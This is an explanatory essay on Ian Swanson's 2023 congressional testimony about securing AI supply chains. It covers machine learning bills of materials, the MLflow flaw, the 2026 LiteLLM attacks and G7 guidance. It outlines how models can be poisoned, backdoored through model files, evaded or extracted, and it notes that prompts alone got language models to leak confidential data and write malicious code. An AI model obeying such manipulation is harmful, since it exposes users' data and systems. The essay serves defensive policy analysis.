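# Ian Swanson's 2023 testimony to Congress on securing AI systems

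## The hearing, the witness and his case in outline

On 12 December 2023, Ian Swanson, the founder and chief executive of the security company Protect AI, testified before a subcommittee of the US House Committee on Homeland Security on how the government should secure artificial intelligence. The subcommittee deals with cybersecurity and with critical infrastructure such as power grids and pipelines. Swanson worried that attackers would target the data, code and other components from which developers build AI systems, and he said little about AI escaping human control. He asked for a list of the components in those systems, protection for the free software they depend on, and a role for startups in making policy.

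A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data. Its developer stores it as a file, which other software loads and runs. Examples include a bank's fraud detector and the large language model behind ChatGPT. Developers usually build on open-source software, which is public code that anyone may reuse and that volunteers often maintain. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. If someone discovers a flaw in a component, an organisation can search its SBOMs to see which of its products contain that component.

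### What the subcommittee wanted to know

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed six weeks earlier, on 30 October, prompted the hearing. Members wanted to know how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and above all its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), should carry out the department's share of the order. The official record is the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In it, the chairman, New York Republican Andrew Garbarino, divides the tasks into securing AI itself and finding ways to use AI in cyber defence.

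The order, which the Federal Register (2023) printed as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gave agencies with authority over critical infrastructure 90 days to send DHS an assessment of how AI might make their sectors easier to break or attack. DHS had 180 days to work the AI Risk Management Framework, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), into the security guidelines for infrastructure owners, and to complete a pilot project that used AI to find and fix flaws in government software. Biden also told the department to set up an advisory board on AI safety and security. This part of the order did not deal specifically with the components of AI systems, so Swanson was in effect proposing additions to the government's tasks.

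President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation did not by itself cancel what agencies had already done. A further order, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 31 January, required officials to review every action taken under 14110 and to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. The DHS deadlines above had passed by then. Swanson wanted requirements, and most of Biden's order produced only guidance, but one provision was more relevant to his case. Biden had told officials to take steps, within 240 days of the infrastructure guidelines' completion, towards making them compulsory. If DHS finished the guidelines exactly on time, that period ran out in late December 2024, four weeks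 before the revocation.

CISA had begun work on AI security before the hearing. Its roadmap for AI set out five lines of effort for 2023 and 2024: using AI in its own work, helping others adopt secure AI systems, protecting infrastructure from malicious uses of AI, working with other agencies and foreign partners, and training and hiring staff (CISA, 2023). Then on 26 November, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre released joint guidelines for secure AI development, co-sealed by 23 cybersecurity organisations in the United States and abroad (CISA, 2023).

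Both documents draw on Secure by Design, CISA's guidance for software makers on addressing security from the design stage on. Its three principles are that makers should take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes, be radically open and accountable about their products, and organise and lead their companies to achieve this. The guidance responds to an old complaint that software companies shipped insecure products and left customers to cope. In the roadmap, CISA treated AI as the next instance of this problem and said that "fundamental security practices still apply". It planned, for example, to check whether existing SBOM tools cover AI software.

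The members liked this approach. "At its core, AI is software," Garbarino said, and he wanted CISA to build AI into its existing efforts rather than create new ones. Eric Swalwell of California, the senior Democrat, was pleased that the agency had not started from scratch. Swanson also praised the roadmap and Secure by Design, but he argued that AI is "different than typical software" because it consists of data and a complex training process as well as code, and that securing it takes different tools. The main disagreement in the hearing was over whether CISA should extend its existing tools or build new ones, though nobody there made much of it.

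### The witnesses

Swanson worked in commercial machine learning before he moved into security. He led the worldwide AI and machine learning business at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm, and was vice president of machine learning at Oracle. Earlier, he founded DataScience.com and held executive posts at American Express, Sprint and Sometrics.

Almost everything in the record about Protect AI in 2023 comes from Swanson. He described it as a cybersecurity company for AI that helps organisations to deploy AI applications safely. He wrote that when he started it, he had to convince industries that AI needed security at all. He also told Representative Morgan Luttrell of Texas that software "from my company and others" could index an organisation's models and create bills of materials for them. He therefore had a commercial interest in at least one of his recommendations, which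 is a reason to examine his arguments closely but not to dismiss them.

Three other witnesses sat beside him:

- Debbie Taylor Moore, who led cybersecurity consulting at IBM, wanted CISA to carry out its roadmap and speed up existing work before inventing anything new.
- Timothy O'Neill, chief information security officer of the data storage company Hitachi Vantara, warned CISA against duplicating the frameworks and test facilities of other agencies.
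- Alex Stamos, chief trust officer of the security company SentinelOne, said that ordinary mid-sized companies were losing to professional extortion gangs, and that AI could give their staff skills that only the richest firms can hire.

Much of the two-hour hearing went to the kind of problem Stamos raised, and to deepfakes, elections and ransom payments. Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, a summary and transcript for Tech Policy Press, found that speakers kept returning to small businesses and local governments. The summary gives Swanson one sentence. The trade publication Industrial Cyber listed his three recommendations without comment in *House Homeland Security Subcommittee examines role of DHS*.

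### The argument

Swanson's fullest version is the prepared statement, Swanson (2023), in *Testimony of Ian Swanson*. He did not number his premises, but they come apart easily enough:

1. Machine learning models already run in critical systems.
2. No business or agency can produce a complete list of the models it uses.
3. The models rest on open-source components that many organisations share.
4. A breach of one shared component could therefore spread widely.
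5. So the government should require both the makers and the users of AI to "see, know, and manage" their AI risk.

Swanson based the first premise on his own experience. He said that millions of models were in operation across the country but gave no source. His argument does not depend on that number, however. He also said that banks had used models to detect fraud, and energy companies to monitor their infrastructure, for more than a decade, and no one at the hearing questioned this.

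He put the second premise as a challenge, asking whether any witness, business or agency could give the committee an inventory of every model in an enterprise or agency, with its stage of development, the data it processes and the people who work on it. None of the other witnesses claimed they could. Moore came close to agreeing with him, since she wanted CISA to find out where AI is running and in which applications. She also referred to an existing "AI usage inventory" that better definitions could improve, and CISA had promised an inventory of its own uses of AI. But Swanson had in mind much more than a list of uses. An agency can record that it uses AI to sort incoming documents without knowing which model does the sorting or who trained it.

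The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth premises. Swanson compared the risk to the attack on the software company SolarWinds, which came to light in 2020. Intruders had secretly altered the company's product updates, so customers installed the malicious code themselves. He wrote that reliance on shared open-source parts "potentially sets the stage" for something similar in AI, with damage that "could be enormous and difficult to quantify". His wording was cautious, and at this point in the statement he gave no example of this happening in AI. The comparison is also imperfect, because the SolarWinds product was commercial and came from a single supplier, but it does show how one compromised source can reach a great many organisations. Judging how likely this is in machine learning requires evidence about supply chain attacks, which the outline leaves out.

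Swanson's conclusion has three parts. To *see* is to have systems that make threats inside machine learning systems visible. To *know* is to locate those threats precisely, which for him means creating a machine learning bill of materials (MLBOM), scanning models and tools for vulnerabilities, and fixing any that are found. To *manage* is to respond quickly when something goes wrong, using written policies, an incident-handling process and human checks on what the system does. The first two parts are hard to separate, because the MLBOM is an inventory and one would expect it under "see", but he puts it under "know".

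The conclusion follows in part. If premises 2 to 4 are true, an organisation that learns of a poisoned component has no quick way to tell whether it is running that component, and a list of its components would help. The list would not show which components are poisoned, which is presumably why he added scanning.

The word "require" is harder to justify. The premises support the claim that organisations would be wise to see, know and manage, but they do not show that organisations will fail to do so unless someone compels them. It is also unclear who would compel them. In his written statement, Stamos described CISA as a "defense-only, non-regulatory agency" and counted this among its virtues.

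Swanson's proposal is also in some tension with Secure by Design. CISA complained that the burden of security had fallen on customers, but Swanson, who endorsed all three of its principles, would have placed duties on customers and makers alike. He could fairly have answered that in machine learning the customer is often a maker too. A bank, for example, may train a public model further on its own data, and no supplier can vouch for the result. But he did not make that argument, and a rule for everyone who uses AI is much broader than a rule for those who sell it.

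### Three recommendations and a cake

Swanson drew three "starting actions" from this argument. First, the government should create an MLBOM standard with NIST because, in his view, SBOMs do not adequately cover the data, algorithms and training that go into a model. Second, it should invest in protecting open-source AI software, partly through bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws. Third, it should keep seeking the views of startups so that large companies do not dominate the conversation. He cited OpenAI as an example of what a startup can do.

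Swanson began his oral testimony by asking the members to imagine a cake in front of them. They didn't know who had baked it, who had delivered it, what was in it or what the recipe was. He asked whether they would eat a slice and answered, "Likely not." He was comparing the cake to the AI systems on which society increasingly depends. When he had finished, Garbarino thanked him and said, for the record, that he probably would have eaten the cake.

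The joke is partly fair. People eat cake from kitchens they have never seen because they trust the shop or the health inspector, and few ask for the recipe. An ingredient list also wouldn't tell them that someone had tampered with the flour. But Swanson wanted more than a list. His story also included the baker and the delivery, which in machine learning correspond to provenance, the record of where a model or dataset came from and how it has changed. Moore made a similar comparison later in the hearing, saying AI should be open like a restaurant that lets diners watch the cooks.

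The cake appears only in Swanson's spoken opening, which differs from his written statement in other ways too. The written statement leaves his question about the inventory open, but in the hearing he answered it, again with "likely not". He also left out two of his most concrete requests. One was that the committee help to expand Senate Bill 3050, which contained a proposal for bug bounties on AI models that the Department of Defense was adopting. The other was that CISA and DHS "mandate and direct other federal agencies" to follow standard security practices when they use open-source AI software or contribute to it. He had only five minutes, and bug bounties did come up later, when Representative Laurel Lee of Florida asked about them. But in his opening he called for members to "invest" in open-source software without naming a bill to amend or an agency to instruct.

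Near the end of his spoken testimony, Swanson said that neither the government nor any business should have AI "without proper security", a stronger claim than any in his written statement. He did not say what would count as proper. Taken literally, the demand would halt a good deal of AI already in use, given how poorly he said organisations know their models. It is also hard to reconcile with his condition, stated in both the written and spoken testimony, that policies must be realistic and enforceable and must not shut down innovation. He may have meant the remark rhetorically.

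Garbarino later sent Swanson written questions, including whether NIST's framework was enough to ensure the secure use of AI and whether the order divided the work sensibly between DHS and CISA. Moore and O'Neill answered theirs, but the House Committee on Homeland Security printed a note under each question to Swanson saying it had received no response by the time of publication.

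## The claim that AI is most exposed in its supply chain

In the second round of questions, Representative Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican, described a future in which AI systems constantly attack each other. Swanson replied with the central claim of his testimony: "What is vulnerable is the supply chain." Protect AI (2023) had written a month earlier, in its November vulnerability report, that the AI industry's security problem was "not in the prompts you type into chatbots".

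The machine learning supply chain is everything that goes into a model and everything the model passes through before use: data, code, open-source packages, pre-trained models, storage and the people involved. Swanson told Congress that attackers will do the most harm there. This is a stronger claim than saying that the chain has weak points, which is fairly easy to show.

### Where an attack can enter

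Suppose a bank trains a fraud detector on records of past payments. Anyone who can alter those records can alter what the model learns, for example by teaching it that a certain kind of theft is normal. Debbie Taylor Moore of IBM called this poisoning in her written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security.

The bank's engineers then install open-source packages, many of which automatically install others. If an attacker has put malicious code in any of these packages, it runs on the bank's machines with the engineers' access. The code may steal passwords and keys without ever touching the model, since they are often worth more.

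Many developers also start from a model that someone else has trained and published. Some model files can hold code as well as numbers, and software that opens such a file may run the code. Protect AI's November report describes this problem in H2O-3, a tool that automatically trains models on data that users upload. H2O-3 accepted models from outsiders and ran any code hidden in them. The report also describes a flaw in Ray, a tool that spreads training across many machines. The flaw let an outsider take over the system.

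The finished model goes into a model registry, where an organisation stores its models and their versions. An intruder there can copy the model or replace it with an altered one, which the bank would then use as its own.

Once the model is in use, an attacker can also target it through its inputs without touching the supply chain, so clean data and clean packages do not stop these attacks. Moore described two of them. Evasion changes the input to change the model's behaviour, and extraction steals a model by sending it queries. With a chatbot, the input can be plain English, and IBM researchers had shown that prompts alone could get large language models to leak confidential information and write malicious code.

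### The flaw in a model registry

Swanson gave the subcommittee one real example of a weak point. He told Representative Lee that his company, "through a bug bounty program", had found a critical flaw in a model registry, which he did not name. An attacker could use the flaw to change code, steal a model or move on to other sensitive systems. Swanson said that NIST and MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the public catalogue of software flaws, had given it a critical score.

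The tool was probably MLflow, a popular open-source program for tracking and storing models, and the flaw was probably CVE-2023-1177. OSV's public database entry, *GHSA-xg73-94fp-g449* (2023), describes a weakness that let outsiders download files from servers hosting the MLflow registry, and rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. The maintainers fixed it in version 2.2.1, released on 2 March 2023. The versions that Databricks and Microsoft run for their customers were not affected.

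Dan McInerney, an engineer at Protect AI, found the flaw and reported it privately to the MLflow project, according to Constantin's *Critical flaw in AI testing framework MLflow*, an article in the trade publication CSO. MLflow did not require a login by default, and more than 800 MLflow servers were open to the internet. Protect AI said in its own announcement, *AIØD*, that MLflow was downloaded over 13 million times a month.

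If this is the right flaw, it came through a bug bounty only in a loose sense. The catalogue record, GCVE's *CVE-2023-1177* (2023), links to a page on the bounty site huntr.dev, which also assigned the catalogue number. But the finder worked for Protect AI, and bounties are meant to attract outsiders. According to Protect AI's *Hacking AI* (2023), an outsider found a way around the first fix on 27 March, through a bounty programme the company had set up on the site. Someone else privately reported a second bypass in April.

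Swanson may have had a later flaw in mind. The November report lists two more MLflow flaws among those found since the company launched its own bounty programme in August 2023, and SecurityWeek's *Over a Dozen Exploitable Vulnerabilities Found in AI/ML Tools* credited the programme's members with the discoveries. One of the two let an attacker overwrite files, which fits his remark about changing code better than a flaw that let an attacker read them. He may also have combined several flaws in a spoken answer. Sources differ on the score for CVE-2023-1177. GCVE lists 9.8 from NIST and 9.3 from huntr.dev but none from MITRE, while Constantin reported a 10. All three scores count as critical.

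The MLflow example shows that registries can be weak and that they hold things worth stealing. It gives less support to Swanson's claim to the subcommittee that AI is "different than typical software". Exposing files to unauthorized users is an old kind of flaw in web servers, and an ordinary update fixed it. Nobody had tampered with MLflow, so this was not an attack like the one on SolarWinds.

Even after the fix, decoy servers, which researchers set up to attract and record attacks, logged attempts to exploit CVE-2023-1177. They logged the first in October 2023, two months before the hearing. According to GCVE's record, they were still logging attempts on 6 September 2026, three and a half years after the fix. Presumably attackers still expect to find servers that nobody has updated.

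### Eighty percent of what?

To show how heavily AI relies on open-source software, Swanson cited a figure of about 80 percent, but he gave different accounts of what it measured. In his written statement, he said that nearly 80 percent of AI, analytics and big data systems use open-source software. He told Gimenez that 80 percent of the components in AI are open source and that "Open-source is at risk." Lee then recalled him saying that 80 percent of open-source software is at risk. Swanson corrected her, repeating that 80 percent of the components in AI are open source.

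His source was Synopsys' *2023 Open Source Security and Risk Analysis Report*. Synopsys, which then sold software for finding and managing open-source code, had audited 1,703 commercial codebases in 2022, mostly for companies involved in mergers and acquisitions. A codebase is an application's code and the libraries it uses. Open-source code appeared in 96 percent of the codebases and made up 76 percent of all the code. In the industry where it was least common, 92 percent of codebases contained some.

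The written version therefore cannot be right, and it understates his case, since nearly every codebase in the AI sector must have contained open source. The spoken version is close to the overall share of code that was open source, although Synopsys did not measure the share of components. The next edition (Synopsys, 2024) appears to report that 96 percent of codebases in the big data and AI sector contained open source, and that 70 percent of the sector's code was open source.

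Lee's version has no basis in the report. Synopsys did measure risk, though. It found that 84 percent of the codebases it checked for security had at least one known vulnerability and 48 percent had a high-risk one. Synopsys (2024) put the high-risk figure for big data and AI at 66 percent the following year. These figures are shares of applications with at least one flawed component, so they do not measure how much open-source software is flawed. Synopsys also cautioned that open source "does not pose any inherent level of risk" and that the danger comes from failing to manage it.

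Swanson needed to show only that AI developers rely heavily on shared code, and the Synopsys report supports that. The report provides no evidence about the rest of the supply chain, because Synopsys counted code and did not examine training data or model files.

### SolarWinds and LiteLLM

The tampered SolarWinds updates were for Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks, and began reaching customers in the spring of 2020. The hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had broken into the system that built the program and added a backdoor. SolarWinds signed the updates as genuine. Up to 18,000 customers installed them, and the hackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The attack became public that December.

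Much of what happened in the SolarWinds attack could happen to an open-source AI package. Users trust its updates, the package often has access to valuable systems, and one successful attack reaches everybody who installs the new version. But SolarWinds was a single company that knew its customers and could warn them, while the maintainers of an open-source package usually have no list of their users. Anyone can inspect what they publish, though, so a crude attack may not last long.

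In 2023 Swanson had no AI case comparable to SolarWinds to cite. There are now at least two, both involving LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program use more than a hundred language models through one interface. Companies also use it to store the keys to their accounts with AI providers. It had over 95 million downloads a month (Paganini, 2026, *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack*).

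On 24 March 2026, a group known as TeamPCP put two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. According to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), the campaign had begun five days earlier with Trivy, a scanner that developers use to find security flaws, and spread to several other packages. LiteLLM's automated build process had installed the compromised scanner. Swanson wanted organisations to scan their AI systems, but a scanner is also part of the supply chain and can be compromised.

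The scale of the attack is uncertain. The security company CloudSEK estimated that it affected 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 automated build systems, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). CloudSEK described this as reconstructed exposure that still needed independent checking, so it is not a count of confirmed thefts. Sources also disagree about how long the malicious versions were online. SC Media reports 40 minutes, but according to an NHS cyber alert, *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, PyPI quarantined them almost three hours after the upload.

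LiteLLM's maintainers then reorganised their release process, according to the Korean forum post *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026). On 21 October, an attacker used that process to publish another malicious version. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported that the company had accidentally published a master key in May and deleted the file but never cancelled the key. The attacker used the key to get an access token for the project's code. With stolen tokens, the attacker could both submit and approve malicious packages, according to Arghire (2026) in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*.

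In *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, an analysis for Microsoft, Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) found that the malware stole credentials and could load further code. The package stayed on PyPI for about two hours. Martin cites the security company Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

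This second attack is the closer parallel to SolarWinds. Neely (2026) explains in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* that the attacker pointed LiteLLM's official release system at a lookalike copy of the code, and the system built, signed and published the result. A careful user who checked the signature would have found it valid. But the malicious version lasted hours, while the Orion updates went undetected for months. Swanson had warned that such a breach could be "enormous and difficult to quantify". Neely points out that nobody yet knows how many systems installed the malicious version, but so far nobody has shown damage on the scale of SolarWinds.

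Both attacks support his claim about shared packages. They provide much less evidence about data and models, because the attackers were after credentials and got them through ordinary software. Neely calls the October attack the week's most instructive AI security incident and notes that it "involved no model at all". The distinction between ordinary software and models matters in deciding whether machine learning needs its own bill of materials.

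### The power grid and the ingredients

Gimenez expected attackers to overwhelm every automated system eventually, and he wanted to know whether the country could run its power grid and pipelines without automation. Swanson told him that the target was the supply chain, which he had compared to the ingredients in a cake. Gimenez replied that he was "actually worried about the critical infrastructure itself". He then agreed that Swanson was right about the supply chain, "food and all that", apparently taking the term to mean the food supply.

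Swanson asked to respond and gave a scenario that fitted the question better. Attackers manipulate a model that an energy company uses to predict when the seals and valves in its pumps will fail. The model then dismisses warnings about pressure, and equipment breaks. Swanson recommended making models more robust and using penetration testing and red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. He also wanted records of which models run in which infrastructure, so that someone could stress-test them.

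Swanson's most vivid example only partly supports his main claim. An attacker could cause the failure by poisoning the training data, which would be a supply chain attack, but also by feeding false sensor readings to a sound model. Knowing where the model came from would not reveal the second attack, so guarding against the failure requires testing the finished model as well as securing its supply chain. Swanson did recommend that testing, so his advice was broader than "what is vulnerable is the supply chain" suggests.

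He did not really answer Gimenez. In case the model fails anyway, the company needs a pressure alarm that works without it, or staff who can run the pipeline by hand. Timothy O'Neill of Hitachi Vantara came closer to an answer a little later, with an example from his time at a health insurer. If its system failed, the insurer planned to approve every request for treatment and sort out the paperwork afterwards.

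### Attackers who use AI

Alex Stamos of SentinelOne agreed with Gimenez that AI systems would be fighting each other. In his written statement, he described AI largely as a tool for both attackers and defenders. He expected it to help criminals exploit newly published flaws faster and write attack code with little human guidance, and said criminals were already using language models to write messages to victims. He thought defenders might have the advantage for now, after a decade of investment, but expected attackers to catch up soon.

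Stamos was most scared in this exchange by malware that could find its own way around a network. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, worked because its makers knew in detail how the plant's network was laid out. Stamos feared that AI-generated malware would not need such knowledge. Someone could get it into an isolated network, perhaps on a device that an employee plugged in by mistake, and it would work out on its own how to take down the power grid.

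Swanson and Stamos could both be right, since attackers can use AI to attack AI supply chains, and Swanson told Gimenez that they would. But the two views lead to different priorities. Many of the companies Stamos had in mind still ran old Microsoft networks that criminals knew how to break into. Such a company could record the origin of every model it owned and still suffer a serious attack by an extortion gang.

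Near the end of the hearing, Garbarino asked Swanson how malicious actors would use AI in their attacks. Swanson said that it would be hard to stay a step ahead of them, and that there would be less risk "as long as we understand the foundation of how these things are built". That is reasonable advice for protecting a model, but it would do little against an AI-written email that persuades an employee to hand over a password.

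## The machine learning bill of materials and MLSecOps

Swanson's first request was for a standard machine learning bill of materials (MLBOM), a machine-readable record of what went into a model. Besides the code listed in an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM), an MLBOM covers the datasets, any model the developers started from, the training process, the provenance of each, and the people responsible. Swanson never listed the fields he wanted, but he mentioned data, algorithms and training processes in his written statement. The inclusion of the people responsible is based on his question about the inventory.

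A machine learning bill of materials has the same purpose as a software bill of materials (SBOM), but its contents differ a good deal, although MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described the concept as "identical to SBOMs, but specifically for machine learning".

### A fraud detector and its record

Take an invented bank that uses a model to detect card fraud. Its engineers downloaded a public model that had already learned to read sequences of payments, trained it further on the bank's own records, and put it to work in March. Its MLBOM might look like this:

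| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code | 60 open-source packages, each with its version |
| Parent model | The public model, with its publisher, version and hash |
| Datasets | The bank's card payments for the past three years and an outside supplier's list of confirmed frauds, each with its source and hash |
| Training | Further training in February, with the settings the engineers used |
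| People | The two engineers who trained the model and the manager who approved it |

A hash is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so the bank can check later that it still has the same file. An SBOM would normally contain only the first row.

Suppose that in June researchers report a serious flaw in one of the 60 packages. The bank searches its MLBOMs and finds within minutes that the fraud detector and two other models use the flawed version. Without these records, someone would have to ask every team. An SBOM would have provided the same benefit, because the flaw is in code, and the same is true of the LiteLLM attacks of 2026. An SBOM would not help the bank if someone discovers a backdoor in the parent model, or if the supplier of the fraud list admits that an intruder altered it, but the other rows of the MLBOM would.

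Suppose a dishonest employee altered the payment records in January so that a certain kind of theft looked legitimate. The bank computed the hash in February, so the hash matches the altered file, every later check succeeds, and the MLBOM accurately lists a poisoned dataset. If the employee had waited until April, a check would have exposed the change. To catch the January change, the bank has to test the data or the model itself. Once the bank knows about the poisoning, it can use the MLBOM to find every model trained on those payments.

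Swanson gave an example of why a bill of materials should record who works on a model. In a 2023 interview on the podcast The Secure Developer, *The Five Pillars Of MLSecOps With Ian Swanson*, he described a healthcare organisation, which he did not name, where an insider stole sensitive data while building models. The organisation looked only at the finished models, so it did not catch the theft quickly and could not reconstruct afterwards what the insider had done.

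Swanson also complained about the document that large companies often have a manager approve when a model goes into use. It is sometimes dozens of pages long, but it describes the model only at that moment. A bank that retrains its fraud detector every week needs a new record each time, and in practice only software can keep up with that.

### A standard, a requirement or advice

Swanson's MLBOM proposal varied in how much it would require. His written recommendation was to create a standard with NIST and other government bodies. A standard would define how to write an MLBOM but would not by itself require anyone to write one. Elsewhere in the same statement, he wrote that makers and users of AI "must create" MLBOMs, and at the hearing he said the country needed to "use and require" them. In a blog post about the hearing, Protect AI proposed to start by "urging the government, its contractors,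 and regulated industries" to adopt them. The company presented this as its advice to the committee, but Swanson's testimony had not singled out those groups.

A standard costs a business little until a customer asks for the record, whereas a requirement on everyone who uses AI would reach almost every business in the country. The blog's version is the easiest to defend, since the government can set conditions on what it buys and regulators already examine how banks manage risk. No member asked Swanson which version he meant.

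Swanson called for a requirement in reply to Representative Luttrell, who had asked how the government could support industry when AI moved too fast for people to follow. Luttrell doubted that anyone could come close to storing that much data, even the national laboratories, which have some of the fastest computers on the planet. According to the record of the House Committee on Homeland Security, Swanson answered that it was both possible and necessary. Luttrell had probably misunderstood what an MLBOM contains, and Swanson didn't correct him. An MLBOM identifies the training data without containing it, so even a model trained on millions of payments needs only a modest file.

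Luttrell then asked, "How do we share that with Rosie's Flower Shop in Magnolia, Texas?" Swanson conceded that this was "a challenge" and offered to work with the members to bring the idea to small and medium-sized businesses.

A small business such as a flower shop is unlikely to train a model, but it may use a chatbot to answer customers or a payment service that screens for fraud. It could ask those suppliers for a machine learning bill of materials (MLBOM), but nobody in the shop would know how to use it. If an MLBOM requirement applied to every user of AI, as Swanson's written statement implies, the shop would have to document systems it cannot inspect. A few minutes later in the hearing, Alex Stamos of SentinelOne offered a more practical approach. He wanted small firms to move to cloud services, where one security team protects many customers, and to hire outside companies to watch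 their networks. Those providers could read MLBOMs for the shop.

### Could any agency list its models?

An organisation can't write MLBOMs for models it doesn't know it has. At the hearing, Swanson answered his own question about a full inventory with "likely not", and the company's answer in the blog post was "No". When Garbarino asked him about the planned AI safety board at DHS, Swanson said the board should take an inventory of models, including where they came from and how developers had built them.

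The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a review of federal agencies' use of AI on the day of the hearing. Twenty of the 23 agencies it examined had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but the auditors found gaps or errors in 15 of the 20 inventories. The government's inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses.

This supports Swanson indirectly, because it concerns uses of AI rather than models. A use may involve several models, or share one model with many other uses. An agency that buys a service may not know which model the supplier is currently running. The agencies were therefore struggling with an easier task than the one Swanson had in mind.

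But Swanson had also set a test that probably few organisations could meet, since he wanted experiments listed as well as models in operation. A useful inventory could begin with the models whose failure would do the most harm and leave the experiments for later. Debbie Taylor Moore separately made a more modest request, that CISA find out where AI was running. This called for an inventory of uses, which the agencies had at least begun.

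### What MLSecOps adds

The MLBOM was part of what Swanson called MLSecOps (machine learning security operations), a larger programme of building security checks into every stage of developing and running a model. The name follows DevSecOps, which does the same for ordinary software, and MLOps, the tools and routines for getting models into use. Swanson said MLOps took off between 2014 and 2018. Guy Podjarny, who interviewed him for The Secure Developer, called MLSecOps a new term and said that Protect AI ran an information hub for it, so the company was helping to define the field in which it sold its products.

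Swanson argued that models need a separate practice because they can go wrong in ways that software usually doesn't. Software that meets its requirements normally keeps working as long as those requirements stay the same, but a model may start giving wrong results because the data has changed, even if nobody has touched the code. Data scientists also tend to work on live systems. They explore sensitive data in notebooks, which are documents that can run code, and install open-source packages there before submitting anything for review. The security team often sees only the finished model.

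He divided MLSecOps into five areas:

- supply chain vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses in the data, code and models that developers build on
- model provenance, which covers who built a model, from what, and how it has changed
- governance, risk and compliance, with attention to how people use a model and whom it affects
- trusted AI, meaning fairness, ethics and bias
- adversarial machine learning, which deals with attempts to fool or manipulate models and which he placed a little further in the future

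Swanson called the bill of materials the foundation for the rest. This is convincing for the first two areas, which are largely about knowing what a model contains and where it came from. For compliance, a bank can show the MLBOM to a regulator as evidence. The MLBOM helps much less with fairness, because a list of datasets won't show that the fraud detector wrongly blocks the cards of people in one neighbourhood more often than in another. Someone has to test the detector's decisions to find that out. The MLBOM won't stop a misleading input either, though testers can use it to choose which models to try.

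Podjarny asked whether existing supply chain tools, such as those of the security company Snyk, were already enough. Swanson replied that the main gap was visibility, and that security teams could apply their existing tests once a bill of materials showed what was in a machine learning system. On this account, much of MLSecOps sounds like ordinary software security extended to teams it had not been reaching.

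### Is AI ordinary software?

Garbarino and Swalwell might have liked that answer, since both wanted CISA to fit AI into its existing programmes. Swalwell said that many established security principles already applied. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA had taken this position in an August 2023 article whose title called AI "no exception" to the rule that software must be secure by design.

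Swanson gave his contrary view, that AI's data and training call for different security tools, when Representative Troy Carter of Louisiana asked what Congress could learn from the lack of regulation of social media.

The other witnesses were not simply for or against this. Timothy O'Neill of Hitachi Vantara warned that several layers of requirements could discourage manufacturers, especially small and medium-sized ones, from adopting AI. But in his written answers after the hearing, he wanted companies to track where their data came from, how it had changed, and who had taken part in developing a model, which is most of what an MLBOM contains. He expected them to do this under NIST's existing framework for secure software development. Moore told the subcommittee not to treat AI as a "totally different thing", but she had also written that traditional security controls alone might not be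 enough.

There was more agreement about what information to record than about which document should contain it. Swanson was right that a list of packages leaves out much of what determines a model's behaviour. But the missing information doesn't necessarily need its own document, because an SBOM could include fields for datasets and training.

### The formats and the law

CycloneDX, a widely used format for SBOMs, had already added support for machine learning models and datasets in version 1.5, released in June 2023, six months before the hearing. Swanson told Podjarny that the groups behind CycloneDX and a rival format, SPDX, had called for a new bill of materials for AI. SPDX added its own sections for AI and datasets in version 3.0, in April 2024. In December 2023, official backing and an agreement on which fields people should fill in were still missing.

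Governments have since supplied some of both. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies set out their aims in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and in May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements. The group calls this an "SBOM for AI", but the contents are those of an MLBOM. They include which models a model was derived from, how its developers trained it, and where each dataset came from, including how the data was collected and labelled.

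The list differs from Swanson's proposal in some ways. It includes the organisations that produced a model but not individual staff, so it would not have identified the insider in his healthcare story. Authors can enter "unknown" for a model's hash if they have no access to the file, as would often be the case for a bank that uses a chatbot over the internet. Italy and Germany led the work, and CISA signed for the United States. NIST, the partner Swanson had wanted, is not among the publishers, although its 2024 guidance on developing generative AI recommended tracking the provenance of models and their components.

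The G7 group accepted both sides of the argument from the hearing. It wrote that AI systems are also software, so ordinary SBOMs still apply, with the new elements added to them. CISA and its partners took a similar approach when they updated the general rules in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published in July. The update covers all software, including AI, but ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cybersecurity centre, notes that AI systems may need additional elements.

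None of this imposes the requirement Swanson called for. The G7 group says its elements are not mandatory and create no legislation. It also warns that the record "by itself is not sufficient" and that organisations must connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. These records overlap with an MLBOM, but a developer can comply without producing one. A June 2026 briefing from the law firm Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, noted that parallel obligations under the Act would be binding once they took effect, and suggested that the G7 guidance could help organisations meet some of them.

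### How complete are the records?

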